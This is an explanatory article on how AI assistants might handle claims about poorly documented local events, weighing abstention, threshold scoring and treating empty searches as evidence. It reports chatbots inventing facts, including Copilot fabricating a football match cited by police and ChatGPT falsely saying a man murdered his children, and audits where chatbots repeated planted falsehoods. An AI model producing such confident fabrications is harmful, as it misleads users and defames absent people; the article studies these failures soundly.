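# How language models should answer claims about local events with little online record

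## What makes a local event hard for a language model to check

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue a passage word by word. Companies have adapted language models into AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that answer questions, including some about the news. About 10% of Americans turn to chatbots for news at least sometimes, according to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an audit of six assistants by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. The best of the six correctly answered more than nine in ten multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. But an event in a small town seldom gets a BBC story and may not get a web page. There is no agreement on how an assistant should answer when a user asks whether such an event happened.

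Two invented claims will serve as running examples. The first is that a lorry hit the only bridge into a town of 5,000 people last spring, and the bridge closed. The second is that police arrested a named teacher from the town's school. Neither the town nor the teacher exists. In each case, a user asks an assistant whether the claim is true.

### The basic terms, applied to the bridge

*Model memory* is what a model can state from its training, without searching. Training text ends at some date, the *training cutoff*. If the cutoff fell in the winter before the collision, model memory holds nothing about the bridge closure, however widely it was reported. A later cutoff helps only if the developer collected pages that mention the closure. Even then, the model may be unable to recall a single notice on a county website, because models are less reliable at recalling facts that appear rarely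 in their training text.

Researchers call rarely mentioned facts the *long tail*. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as a distribution in which a small fraction of facts occur very often and most occur rarely. The paper counts as long-tail both events newer than a model's cutoff and older events that little present-day text mentions. The bridge could easily move from the first group to the second without ever being well recorded.

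*Retrieval* means fetching documents, usually by web search, for the model to read before it answers. For the bridge, an assistant might search the town's name with "bridge closed lorry" and find the highway authority's notice, which would nearly settle the matter. It might instead find a report of a collision at a different bridge, in another town with the same name, or find nothing. Retrieval can reach pages published after the training cutoff, but it doesn't help when nobody has written about the event online.

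A *hallucination* is a fluent statement presented as fact that has no basis in the model's sources or in the world. For example, an assistant that has read nothing about the bridge might reply that it closed on 14 April, after a lorry struck the parapet, and reopened in June, when none of this happened. Training makes such replies likely because a model learns by predicting text, and for a rare fact, as Badhe and colleagues explain, a generic continuation is often a better guess than the true one. Their example is a model that assumes a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. News reports of lorries hitting bridges resemble one another, so a model can produce another one without any information about this bridge. A confident statement that no collision took place can be just as baseless.

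*Abstention* means declining to confirm or deny a claim because the model lacks grounds to do either. An assistant that replies "I found nothing about a closure, and I can't tell whether there was one" has abstained. Abstaining differs from refusing a harmful request. An assistant that won't discuss the named teacher for privacy reasons has refused, and it would presumably refuse even if it had the court record.

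*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an assistant gives a 70% chance that the bridge closed. The bridge either closed or stayed open, so that outcome alone can't show whether 70% was the right figure. Checking calibration requires looking at many claims to which the assistant gives 70% and seeing whether about 70% of them are true.

### Why the record is thin

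A local event has a *thin record* when there are few or no pages about it that a model could have trained on or can find by searching. Even an event that everybody in town knows about can have a thin record. The bridge is an example, because 5,000 people would have had to find another way home.

If no reporter covered a local event, better search technology will not help a language model find a news story about it. The area may have no local newspaper. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) gives the latest count from Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school: 170 American papers closed between July 2025 and August 2026, nearly three a week, and 238 counties now have no locally based source of news. New outlets replace some of the loss; 75 started in the past year, and most of the recent ones are digital. A surviving paper may also have too few reporters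 to send one. The Southern Illinoisan, a regional paper, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. The shortage is wider when measured by the number of journalists instead of papers. *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis*, from the advocacy group Rebuild Local News, classes 70% of US counties as severely undercovered.

Residents will still have written about the closure, mostly to each other. A town's Facebook group may have photographs of the lorry, an argument about the driver and daily news of the diversion, but if the group is private, search engines and training crawlers can't access any of it. Public posts are easier to reach, though many soon disappear. The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* tracked nearly five million public tweets in the spring of 2023, and 18% were no longer publicly visible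 by mid-June.

The town council probably discussed the bridge too, and its minutes would be excellent evidence. But many small councils publish their minutes as scans of the signed paper copy. These scans are images, so a text search won't find the word "bridge" in them until someone runs character-recognition software. Minutes also come out late, because a council commonly approves them at its next meeting.

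Other pages are ordinary text, but access to them is restricted. A paywall blocks non-subscribers and usually blocks software as well. Many publishers also use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) they don't want on their sites. Compliance is voluntary, though the large AI companies' crawlers generally honour it. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined these files on about four thousand news and misinformation sites. Among sites that had such a file, 60% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. The text that remains open to AI developers therefore leans towards publishers with poor records for accuracy.

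AI companies use different crawlers to gather training text and to retrieve pages while a user waits for an answer, so blocking can affect a model's memory and its retrieval separately. Search Engine Journal reports that BuzzStream, a software vendor, checked 100 top American and British news sites and found that 79% block at least one training crawler and 71% block at least one retrieval crawler. An assistant that obeys a retrieval block may be unable to open a story that the user can read in a browser.

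Those counts cover large publishers, so it is less clear how much this matters for a town of 5,000. In South Africa, only 30.4% of 263 surveyed news sites block an AI crawler, and smaller outlets do so less often, according to the Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate*. A village weekly may never have edited its robots.txt file. But many American local papers belong to chains that set one policy for all their titles. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) describes local publishers blocking even the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves copies of web pages. Large publishers started this practice because they feared AI companies would take their articles from the Archive's collection.

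Those copies matter because pages disappear. Pew Research Center sampled just under a million web pages from 2013 to 2023 and found that a quarter were no longer accessible in October 2023. Most of the missing pages had been on websites that still worked. The rest, 9% of the whole sample, were on sites that no longer worked at all, as happens when a newspaper closes and nobody pays for its web address. The Internet Archive later checked a larger set of Pew's addresses against its own collection, the Wayback Machine, and found that saved copies cut the missing share from about one page in four to one in ten (*Gone but Not Forgotten*, 2026).

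Deleted pages are probably less of an obstacle to checking a claim about last spring than one about ten years ago. When Pew checked in 2023, 38% of its sampled pages from 2013 were gone, compared with 8% of those from 2023. Both figures may understate the loss of pages about small towns, because Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and could not count pages too obscure for Common Crawl to have collected. Pew also found broken links more often on city governments' pages than at any other level of government. Some deletions are deliberate and proper. A highway authority may take down its closure notice on the day the bridge reopens, and a newspaper may remove a report of an arrest after prosecutors drop the case.

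A local event is even harder to check when the town's people speak a language with few speakers online, because there are fewer pages in that language and models learn less from each one. Badhe and colleagues attribute part of this to the way models split text into pieces before reading it. Software tuned on English breaks words from less common languages into long strings of fragments, which weakens what the model can learn from them. Search is also less reliable. Stanford HAI found that when assistants could not find the relevant Hindi article, they answered from English pages on the same broad subject, even though Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers. For a bridge in a small town, there may be no English page, or only one about a different bridge.

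Several of these causes can easily affect the same event. The weekly paper may have closed in March, the county may have overwritten its notice, the minutes may be a scan, and the photographs may be in a private group. A search then finds nothing, just as it would if the user had misremembered the town or made the whole thing up.

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against the bridge claim than against the claim about the teacher. Closing the only bridge into a town obliges many organizations to publish something, including the highway authority, the bus company, the school and perhaps the ambulance service. An arrest may produce one line in a police log, or nothing that the public can see, and in some countries law or press custom keeps a suspect's name out of print until there is a charge.

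### What each answer can cost

The event happened or it did not, and the assistant can confirm it, deny it or give no verdict. That makes six outcomes.

| The assistant's answer | The event happened | The event did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms it | Correct confirmation | False confirmation |
| Denies it | False denial | Correct denial |
| Gives no verdict | A true claim stays unsettled | A false claim stays unsettled |

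An answer given as a probability doesn't fit neatly into any one row of the table. Most readers take "very likely" as a confirmation, and they can take "I found no evidence of this" as a denial, though it is literally an abstention. Some correct outcomes are also lucky, since an assistant that confirms every claim will be right about every real closure.

A *false confirmation* of the bridge claim wastes people's time and money. A haulier who believes that the bridge is still shut sends lorries the long way round, and visitors stay away from shops that are open. The error usually doesn't last long, since anyone who drives to the river can see the bridge. A *false denial* sends the haulier's driver to a closed bridge. It can also harm someone who told the truth. If a shopkeeper claims on insurance for the weeks without customers, and an assistant tells the insurer's clerk that the bridge did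 not close, the honest claim starts to look fraudulent.

Judged on the same terms as the bridge case, falsely confirming the teacher's arrest is a much worse error than falsely denying it. It harms a teacher who is outside the conversation and has no chance to object, may never learn what the assistant told a parent, and can lose a job or a reputation over it. Nobody can correct the mistake by going to look, as they could with the bridge, and it can also harm another person with the same name. A false denial harms parents who would have acted on a true warning, pupils if the alleged offence concerned them, and the person who passed on the news and now looks like a slanderer. How serious that harm is depends on the reason for the arrest, and the assistant knows no more about the reason than about the arrest itself.

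Giving no verdict avoids both errors, but the haulier still has to choose a road and the parent is as worried as before. If the assistant answers every question about a small town this way, people there get much less from it than people in a city that still has newspapers. Declining to judge the claim about the teacher may even strengthen the rumour, if the parent takes it as a sign that there is something to hide.

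There are three main views of what the assistant should do. The first is that it should neither confirm nor deny a local event until it has a source that supports doing so. The second is that it should estimate how probable the event is, counting an empty search as stronger evidence against the event the more likely the search would be to find a real one. The third is that it should start from the user's report, since the user may be closer to the event than any online source, and depart from that report only when it has a reason to.

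## The case for giving no verdict without a source

Under the first view, an assistant needs a source only to confirm or deny a local event. Without one, it can still describe what it found, such as a report of a collision at a different bridge, and say what kind of document would settle the question.

The main reason to require a source for a verdict is that users can learn very little from a reply's wording about whether it is true. A model describes a real road closure and an invented one in the same tone, so a haulier asking about the road can't tell them apart. If the model links to the highway authority's notice, the haulier can open it and check the date. Without any record, the model can only draw on what such events are usually like, which someone who lives in the town knows at least as well.

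### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam. Developers rank models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about the bridge that picks "yes" or "no" at random gets half a point on average, while a model that abstains gets none. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a reply that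 contains factual errors.

Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so a change that reduces invention can appear to make the model worse. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, demonstrates this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and withheld the answer if the model judged its two attempts inconsistent. Wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that ranks models on accuracy would therefore have ranked the version that withheld answers lower.

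Access to the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that the grading still rewards a guess when a search yields no confident answer. Searches about a town with little online record usually fail in this way.

Kalai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect bad guesses about small places. In the first stage of training, a model only learns to predict text. They show that after this stage, the model should make errors on facts that follow no pattern at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed from the proportion of items that appear in it only once. Kalai and colleagues mention town meeting notes as a place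 where such one-off facts occur.

The result requires many possible wrong answers, such as the 364 wrong dates for a birthday, so it applies to the date of the bridge's closure but gives no useful bound for a yes-or-no question. Later training can also teach a model to abstain. *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers from OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

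### The threshold rule

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Whoever sets the test picks a confidence threshold, *t*, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

Suppose that an answer has probability *p* of being right. Its expected score is the chance of being right times 1, minus the chance of being wrong times the penalty:

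*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Putting both terms over 1 − *t* simplifies this to:

(*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The denominator is always positive, so the score is above zero when *p* is greater than *t* and below zero when *p* is smaller. Abstaining always scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds *t*, if that confidence is accurate.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, an error that the 2026 version corrects.) A model that is 80% sure about the bridge gains an average of 0.8 points from being right and loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from being wrong, so its expected score for answering is 0.2. If it is 60% sure, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and it should abstain. The table gives the expected score for several thresholds, starting with ordinary grading, where wrong answers have no penalty.

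| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if 60% sure | Score if 80% sure | Score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Under the same formula, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*) if a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good. Suppose falsely confirming the teacher's arrest does 99 times as much harm as correctly confirming it does good. The assistant should then confirm the arrest only if it is more than 99% sure. A false denial could have a lower penalty, and so a lower threshold.

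Kalai and colleagues use a single penalty for all errors, though they accept that the right penalty depends on the case, because an invented meaning for an acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so an assistant talking to a worried parent would have to judge the stakes for itself.

This rule only partly supports requiring a source, because it concerns only confidence. Under the rule, a model that was 99.5% sure of the arrest from memory alone could confirm it. The argument for requiring a source also needs the premise that a model's confidence about local events is unreliable when no document backs it.

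The 2026 paper offers some evidence for that addition. Kalai and colleagues included the scoring rule in each SimpleQA question and tested four leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining every time. The companies have since released newer models, and SimpleQA does not test knowledge of small towns, so the size of the problem today is uncertain. A model with well-calibrated confidence about such places would weaken the case for always demanding a source.

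### Supported, refuted or insufficient

Researchers who check claims against documents often use three verdicts. A claim is *supported* if the evidence states or directly implies it, and *refuted* if the evidence contradicts it. Otherwise the evidence is *insufficient*. The highway authority's closure notice would support the bridge claim. A bus company's log of daily crossings throughout the spring would refute it. A regional paper that didn't mention the bridge would be insufficient evidence.

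In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) applied these verdicts on a large scale. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A second model extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with Wikipedia or with pages from a vetted list of other sites. Its instructions were never to count a claim as refuted just because the evidence didn't mention it. If an article dates a school to 1920, evidence that gives 1850 refutes the claim, but evidence that mentions only that the school is in Paris is insufficient.

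The checking model sometimes broke the rule even when it was written out, so the researchers added a program that looked for phrases such as "does not mention" in the explanation of each "refuted" verdict and changed those verdicts to "insufficient". The program changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. A human reviewer who checked 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" ones and 82% of the "refuted" ones. An assistant that made the same mistake about the bridge might read a page on the town's roads, find no mention of a closure, and tell the insurer's clerk that the shopkeeper's story was false.

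The rule leaves many claims without a verdict. GPT-5-mini started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and then wrote about the subjects that each article linked to. One link away from Bush, 4% of claims had insufficient evidence for a verdict. Six links away, 43% did, even though the researchers counted only subjects with a Wikipedia page. The share of refuted claims never rose above 2%.

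Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model contains more knowledge about obscure subjects than the evidence can confirm. That may be so, but the rule would produce a low share of refuted claims even if it were not. When a model invents a detail about an obscure person, usually no page contradicts it, so the rule classes the invention as having insufficient evidence too. The rule also gives the same verdict whichever source omits a claim. A complete register of road closures that omits the bridge is much better evidence against a closure than a newspaper that omits it, and the second view is an attempt to use that difference.

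### What happened when chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests leading chatbots on false claims spreading online. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots gave no answer to 31% of prompts in August 2024 and answered every prompt in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of responses that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

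The 2025 test used ten false claims about politics, health, international affairs and companies (Euronews, 2025). Each chatbot received every claim in a neutral prompt, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt designed to get around its safeguards. NewsGuard attributes the rise to web search, which let chatbots answer from unreliable pages, including some planted by propaganda networks. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* adds that developers had also updated the chatbots to decline fewer prompts.

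The chatbots also gave more correct answers. NewsGuard sorts responses into false claims, non-responses and debunks, so by subtraction the share of debunks rose from 51% to 65%. For every hundred prompts, the chatbots produced 14 more debunks and 17 more falsehoods. The threshold rule weighs the two by adding a point for each debunk and subtracting a penalty for each falsehood. With a penalty of 1, the score per hundred prompts fell slightly, from 33 to 30. With a penalty of 3, it fell from −3 to −40. Abstaining less often therefore made little difference overall if a falsehood does as much harm as a debunk does good, but made the results much worse if it does three times as much.

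The audit cannot show how abstention affects true claims, because every claim in it was false and a chatbot that denied everything would have had a perfect score. The rate of false claims also varied by month. NewsGuard (2025) found them in 28.5% of responses in June 2025, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives 20% for July, so August may have been an unusually bad month. The non-response rate fell more steadily, from 11.5% in June to 5% in July and zero in August. These results predate the current models.

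Perplexity repeated false claims in 47% of its responses. Gemini did so in 17%, up from 7% a year earlier, while Claude's share did not change. Many of the bad answers cited sources, and according to Axios, some chatbots confused established publications with Russian imitations. A rule requiring a source therefore has to require a reliable one, or an assistant can satisfy it by citing a planted page.

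### Two confident inventions

In October 2025, West Midlands Police were advising a Birmingham safety group on a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. Their report of 24 October stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, reports that an interviewee from the force traced the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot. The chief constable had told MPs that the force did not use AI. He later apologised to them (The Guardian, *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error*, 2026) and accepted that the error came from Copilot.

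Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* describes the invented match as part of the justification for banning Maccabi's supporters, but the dates make its role less clear. The safety group advised the ban on 16 October, eight days before the written report, and Cooke found that police had not mentioned the match in their briefing that day. He did think the commanders would already have had the report's inaccuracies in mind, and the group intended to use the report to consider the question afresh. He also listed seven other errors in the report, without linking any of them to AI, and concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment.

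According to Gizmodo's *British police used Microsoft Copilot for faulty report*, West Ham had played the Greek team Olympiacos on the day in question, so anyone who looked up the fixture could have refuted the claim in the police report. An invented bridge closure in a small town could go uncorrected for much longer, because there would be little online record to check it against.

The second case is closer to the example of the teacher. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. This was false, but heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the reply also included his real home town and the correct number, genders and ages of his children. Those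 details would make the rest more convincing to anyone who knew the family. Holmen told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that some people think there is no smoke without fire.

In 2025 the privacy group noyb helped Holmen complain to Norway's data protection authority. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* quotes noyb's argument that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small disclaimer. Nobody has established why ChatGPT produced the story, and a single conversation can't show how often this happens. But Holmen had not asked about a crime, so a source requirement that covered only yes-or-no questions would have missed this reply. The requirement also has to cover accusations that an assistant makes unprompted.

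### What the rule costs people in small places

The main objection to this rule is that it gives people in small places useless answers most often. In a town of 5,000, an assistant might give no verdict on claims about a bridge, a school closure and a council vote. The rule would therefore serve some places much worse than others, even though it treats every claim alike.

How much those residents lose depends on how accurate the withheld answers would have been. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, with no scoring rule in the question, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of questions unanswered, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When instructed to make its best guess every time, it left only 1.5% unanswered, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were correct, so abstaining had mostly kept errors from the user.

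Guesses about the bridge would probably do better than that. A SimpleQA question may ask for the years in which a politician held office, which has many possible wrong answers, while the question of whether the bridge closed has only two possible answers. A guess might be right often enough to help the haulier, who loses some time if it is wrong. The objection is therefore strongest for claims like this one, where an error does little harm and is easy to discover, and weakest for the claim about the teacher.

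An assistant can decline to give a verdict and still be useful. Kalai and colleagues note that a model can express doubt by hedging, leaving out uncertain details or asking a question, as well as by saying "I don't know". Suppose an insurer's clerk is checking a shopkeeper's claim and asks whether a local bridge was closed. The assistant could list the sites it searched and the months it covered, and say it found no mention of a closure. It could ask which river the bridge crosses, in case another town has the same name. It could add that the highway authority should have a log of closures, and that the council's minutes may exist only as scans. The clerk could then settle the claim with one email to the right office.

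Models are also better able to give this kind of help than to recall the closure. Highway authorities in thousands of places keep similar records, so training text describes the practice many times but may mention the closure once or never. In the teacher's case, an assistant could explain which court would list a criminal charge and whether the public can see the list, without judging whether the accusation is true.

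A model that directs users to a source instead of giving a verdict can still be wrong. It might name an office that doesn't exist or claim to have checked a site it never opened, so its account of the search should come from the log of pages retrieved. Following its directions also takes time. The insurer's clerk can wait a week for the highway authority to reply, but a haulier who has to choose a route at five in the morning would get more use from a rough estimate of the chance that the bridge is shut.

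## The case for an estimate that counts an empty search as evidence

On the second view, an assistant can give the haulier a rough estimate even if it has little information beyond an empty search, because missing news is evidence too. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the search was to find something if the event had happened.

### When silence is informative

People reason this way constantly, often in words close to the title of Sanford Goldberg's *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, gives everyday cases in a column for the Illinois Times. A fan who fears that a team will trade its star player can take a lack of news as a sign that it hasn't yet. Someone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can assume it is still standing. But a friend of Goldberg's used the same reasoning to deny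 that extreme poverty had fallen over the previous two decades. It had fallen a great deal, but the press had paid little attention.

Goldberg thinks the problem is especially serious for local news, because many people still expect as much coverage as they had before so many outlets closed. A language model may also overestimate current coverage, since much of its training text predates the closures.

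Goldberg's longer account gives five conditions for trusting silence, which Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, adopt in a slightly different form. Applied to the bridge, they are roughly these:

- *Source existence*: some newspaper, authority or other source follows events of this kind.
- *Reliable coverage*: that source would have learned of the closure and reported it.
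- *Sufficient interval*: enough time has passed for the report to appear.
- *Silence*: no report has reached the person who is wondering.
- *Receptivity*: a report would have reached that person if there had been one.

There has been plenty of time for reports of a closure last spring to appear, though an assistant couldn't assume that about a collision that happened an hour ago. The other conditions are less likely to hold. The county may have no newspaper, and the assistant may be unable to open the one page that mentions the closure. Pedersen and Kallestrup also discuss the philosopher Axel Gelfert's point that news has to spread beyond whoever first had it. A global news agency relies on its reporters in the field, and national agencies often rely on the global one. If the highway authority wrote the closure in a logbook and told nobody else, the news never started to spread.

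The bridge meets several of these conditions only partly, which is easier to express with probabilities than with a list of requirements. Pedersen and Kallestrup refer readers to the philosopher of science Elliott Sober, who compares how probable an observation is under each of two hypotheses. Silence favours "it didn't happen" over "it happened" if silence was more probable without the event than with it. In Sober's main example, a fossil of an intermediate form is good evidence that two species share an ancestor. Failing to find one is very weak evidence against a shared ancestor, because so few animals leave a fossil that anybody finds.

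If finding a closure notice would make the closure more probable, then searching and not finding one must make it less probable, at least slightly. The probability before the search is the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, so if one result would raise it, the other must lower it. The saying that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence is therefore false if taken literally.

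### The formula

Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the event happened. Let *c*, the *coverage*, be the probability that the event, if it happened, left a record that this search would have found. To keep the formula short, assume that the search never finds a record of an event that didn't happen. Real searches sometimes do. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention an obituary of the elder George Bush that Der Spiegel put online in 2012, while he was alive.

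A search can then come back empty in two ways. Either the event happened and the search missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *c*), or the event didn't happen, which has probability 1 − *p*. Together these come to 1 − *pc*. The probability that the event happened, given an empty search, is the first of these divided by the total:

*p*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *pc*)

The same result is easier to use in odds. An empty search multiplies the odds that the event happened by 1 − *c*. If coverage is 0.9, even odds become ten to one against.

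Consider the claim that a cabinet minister resigned last spring, starting at *p* = 0.5. Nearly every news site in the country would have reported a resignation, so suppose that coverage is 0.98. After an empty search, the probability that the claim is true falls to 0.5 × 0.02/(1 − 0.49), or about 2%.

The other claim is that the bridge closed. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that anybody reported the closure on a public web page, a 0.6 chance that the search engine has indexed the page if it exists, and a 0.5 chance that the assistant's query brings it up if it is indexed. Coverage is the product, 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. With a prior of 0.5, an empty search lowers the probability that the bridge closed to 0.5 × 0.85/(1 − 0.075), or about 46%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how the same search result can nearly settle one claim and barely change the probability of the other.

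With a threshold of 0.75, an assistant should deny the resignation, because it is 98% sure that there wasn't one. It should give no verdict on the bridge, because it is only 54% sure that the bridge stayed open. A strict source requirement leads to the same answer about the bridge but a worse one about the minister, because the assistant would have to withhold a verdict until it found a page that contradicted the resignation, such as a report of the minister at work the following month.

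For a claim that starts at even odds, the threshold *t* determines how much coverage the assistant needs before it denies the claim. It needs at least two thirds when *t* = 0.75, eight ninths when *t* = 0.9, and about 99% when *t* = 0.99.

Splitting coverage into three factors also helps show when further searching is worthwhile. A perfect query would raise only the last factor, bringing coverage to 0.3, and an empty search would still leave a 41% chance that the bridge is closed. Checking the highway authority's register of closures could lower that probability much further. If the register includes 95% of closures and this one isn't in it, the probability falls to about 5%, and the assistant can deny the claim.

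Ten empty searches are not much stronger evidence than one, because they tend to fail for the same reason. If nobody reported the closure online, all ten will fail. Even a perfect search of the whole public web would have coverage of only 0.5 and would leave the probability at 33%. An assistant that treated the ten searches as independent would instead multiply the odds by 0.85 ten times and get a probability of 16%, low enough for a denial.

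Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, objects to the view that absence of evidence counts when researchers strongly expected to find some. Palaeogeologists argue from missing evidence even though they seldom expect to find any. Brewer proposes that such arguments are worth making because they give researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The formula avoids part of this objection because it doesn't require any minimum expectation of finding evidence before an empty search counts. But Brewer's proposal still fits the bridge example fairly well. An empty search that moves the estimate from 50% to 46% gives the haulier almost no information about the road. It can still prompt the assistant to check whether the town has a newspaper and whether the council's minutes are scans, which would improve its estimate of coverage.

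### Putting the estimate into words

The 46% figure is less exact than it sounds. If coverage could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.4, the probability could be anywhere from 49% to 38%. The assistant would do better to tell the haulier that the chance is a little under even, and that the empty search hardly changed it because closures in towns of this size often leave no page that a search can find. Saying only "I found no reports" would be enough for the claim about the minister, where a reader can reasonably take it as a denial, but not for the claim about the bridge.

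OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for model behaviour, loosely supports this approach. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" among the defaults in one version. It is a guideline, the kind of default that context can most easily override, while the defaults against lying and factual errors rank a level higher. Another guideline is to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

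A flat "no" about the bridge would go against the guideline on uncertainty. But "I can't tell" and "a little under even" both express uncertainty, so the guideline allows either withholding a verdict or giving an estimate. The guideline on assumptions gives some support to the estimate, because an assistant following it would tell the haulier how much coverage it is assuming. A line in the Spec also doesn't establish how ChatGPT behaves. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its models, and they introduce tests of how closely the models follow it.

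### Where a coverage figure could come from

To measure coverage, a researcher needs a list of events that doesn't depend on publicity. Permit records for marches are a good example in cities that require permits, since organizers need one whether or not a reporter comes. The researcher can search for each march on the list and count how many appear in the results. If 30 out of 200 do, coverage is about 15% for marches in that city with that search tool. A highway authority's log of closures could serve the same purpose for bridges, as could a court's list of hearings for criminal charges.

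Such lists include marches that organizers called off after getting a permit, and counting those marches as missed makes coverage look too low. The lists also leave out protests held without a permit. An average coverage rate can mislead too, because a march of five thousand people is much more likely to make the news than a vigil of twelve.

A comparison with newspaper archives measures how often reporters covered local events, but the assistant also has to find the report, possibly years later and behind a paywall. The assistant may, however, find a bus company's notice about an event that no newspaper covered. The rate of newspaper coverage could therefore overstate or understate how often a web search would find a record of an event.

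An assistant can work with a very rough estimate of coverage when coverage is far from the level that would change its answer. At even odds and a threshold of 0.75, that level is two thirds, so the assistant should withhold a verdict whether coverage is 0.05 or 0.4. It does need to recognize whether a source would almost certainly have included the event or could easily have left it out.

Misjudging coverage can lower an assistant's score considerably. Suppose an assistant assumes that its search for the bridge has coverage of 0.9, when the true figure is 0.15. It calculates a 9% chance that the bridge closed, and denies the claim. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, that denial has an expected score of 0.54 − 0.46 × 3, or about −0.84. Now suppose it makes the opposite mistake about the minister, assuming coverage of 0.5 instead of 0.98. It withholds a verdict and misses an expected gain of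 0.92 points, so the two mistakes lower its expected score by about the same amount. But if a wrong answer loses 9 points, assuming too much coverage lowers the expected score by about 3.6 points, and assuming too little lowers it by 0.8. When false denials do a lot of harm, an assistant should therefore lean towards assuming low coverage.

### Can models judge coverage?

The main objection to the second view is that models judge coverage poorly, and there is now direct evidence on this. Database designers have long faced a simpler version of the problem. Under the *closed-world assumption*, a fact missing from a database counts as false, while under the *open-world assumption* it stays unknown. The closed-world assumption suits a railway timetable, where an unlisted train is not scheduled, but not a town's Facebook page. In the formula, the closed-world assumption sets coverage at 1, so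 an empty search proves the event didn't happen.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell which assumption fits. Its benchmark, CROWN-QA, contains 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples on subjects such as student records, grant rules and lists of conference papers. Both examples in a pair have the same question and the same facts, which don't include the thing asked about. They differ only in how the text describes the coverage of those facts.

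In one pair of examples, the question is whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and the evidence is three titles that don't contain the phrase. The correct answer is "no" when the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, and "unknown" when they come from a "highlights digest". A model that always answers "no", or always answers "unknown", gets exactly one example right in every pair.

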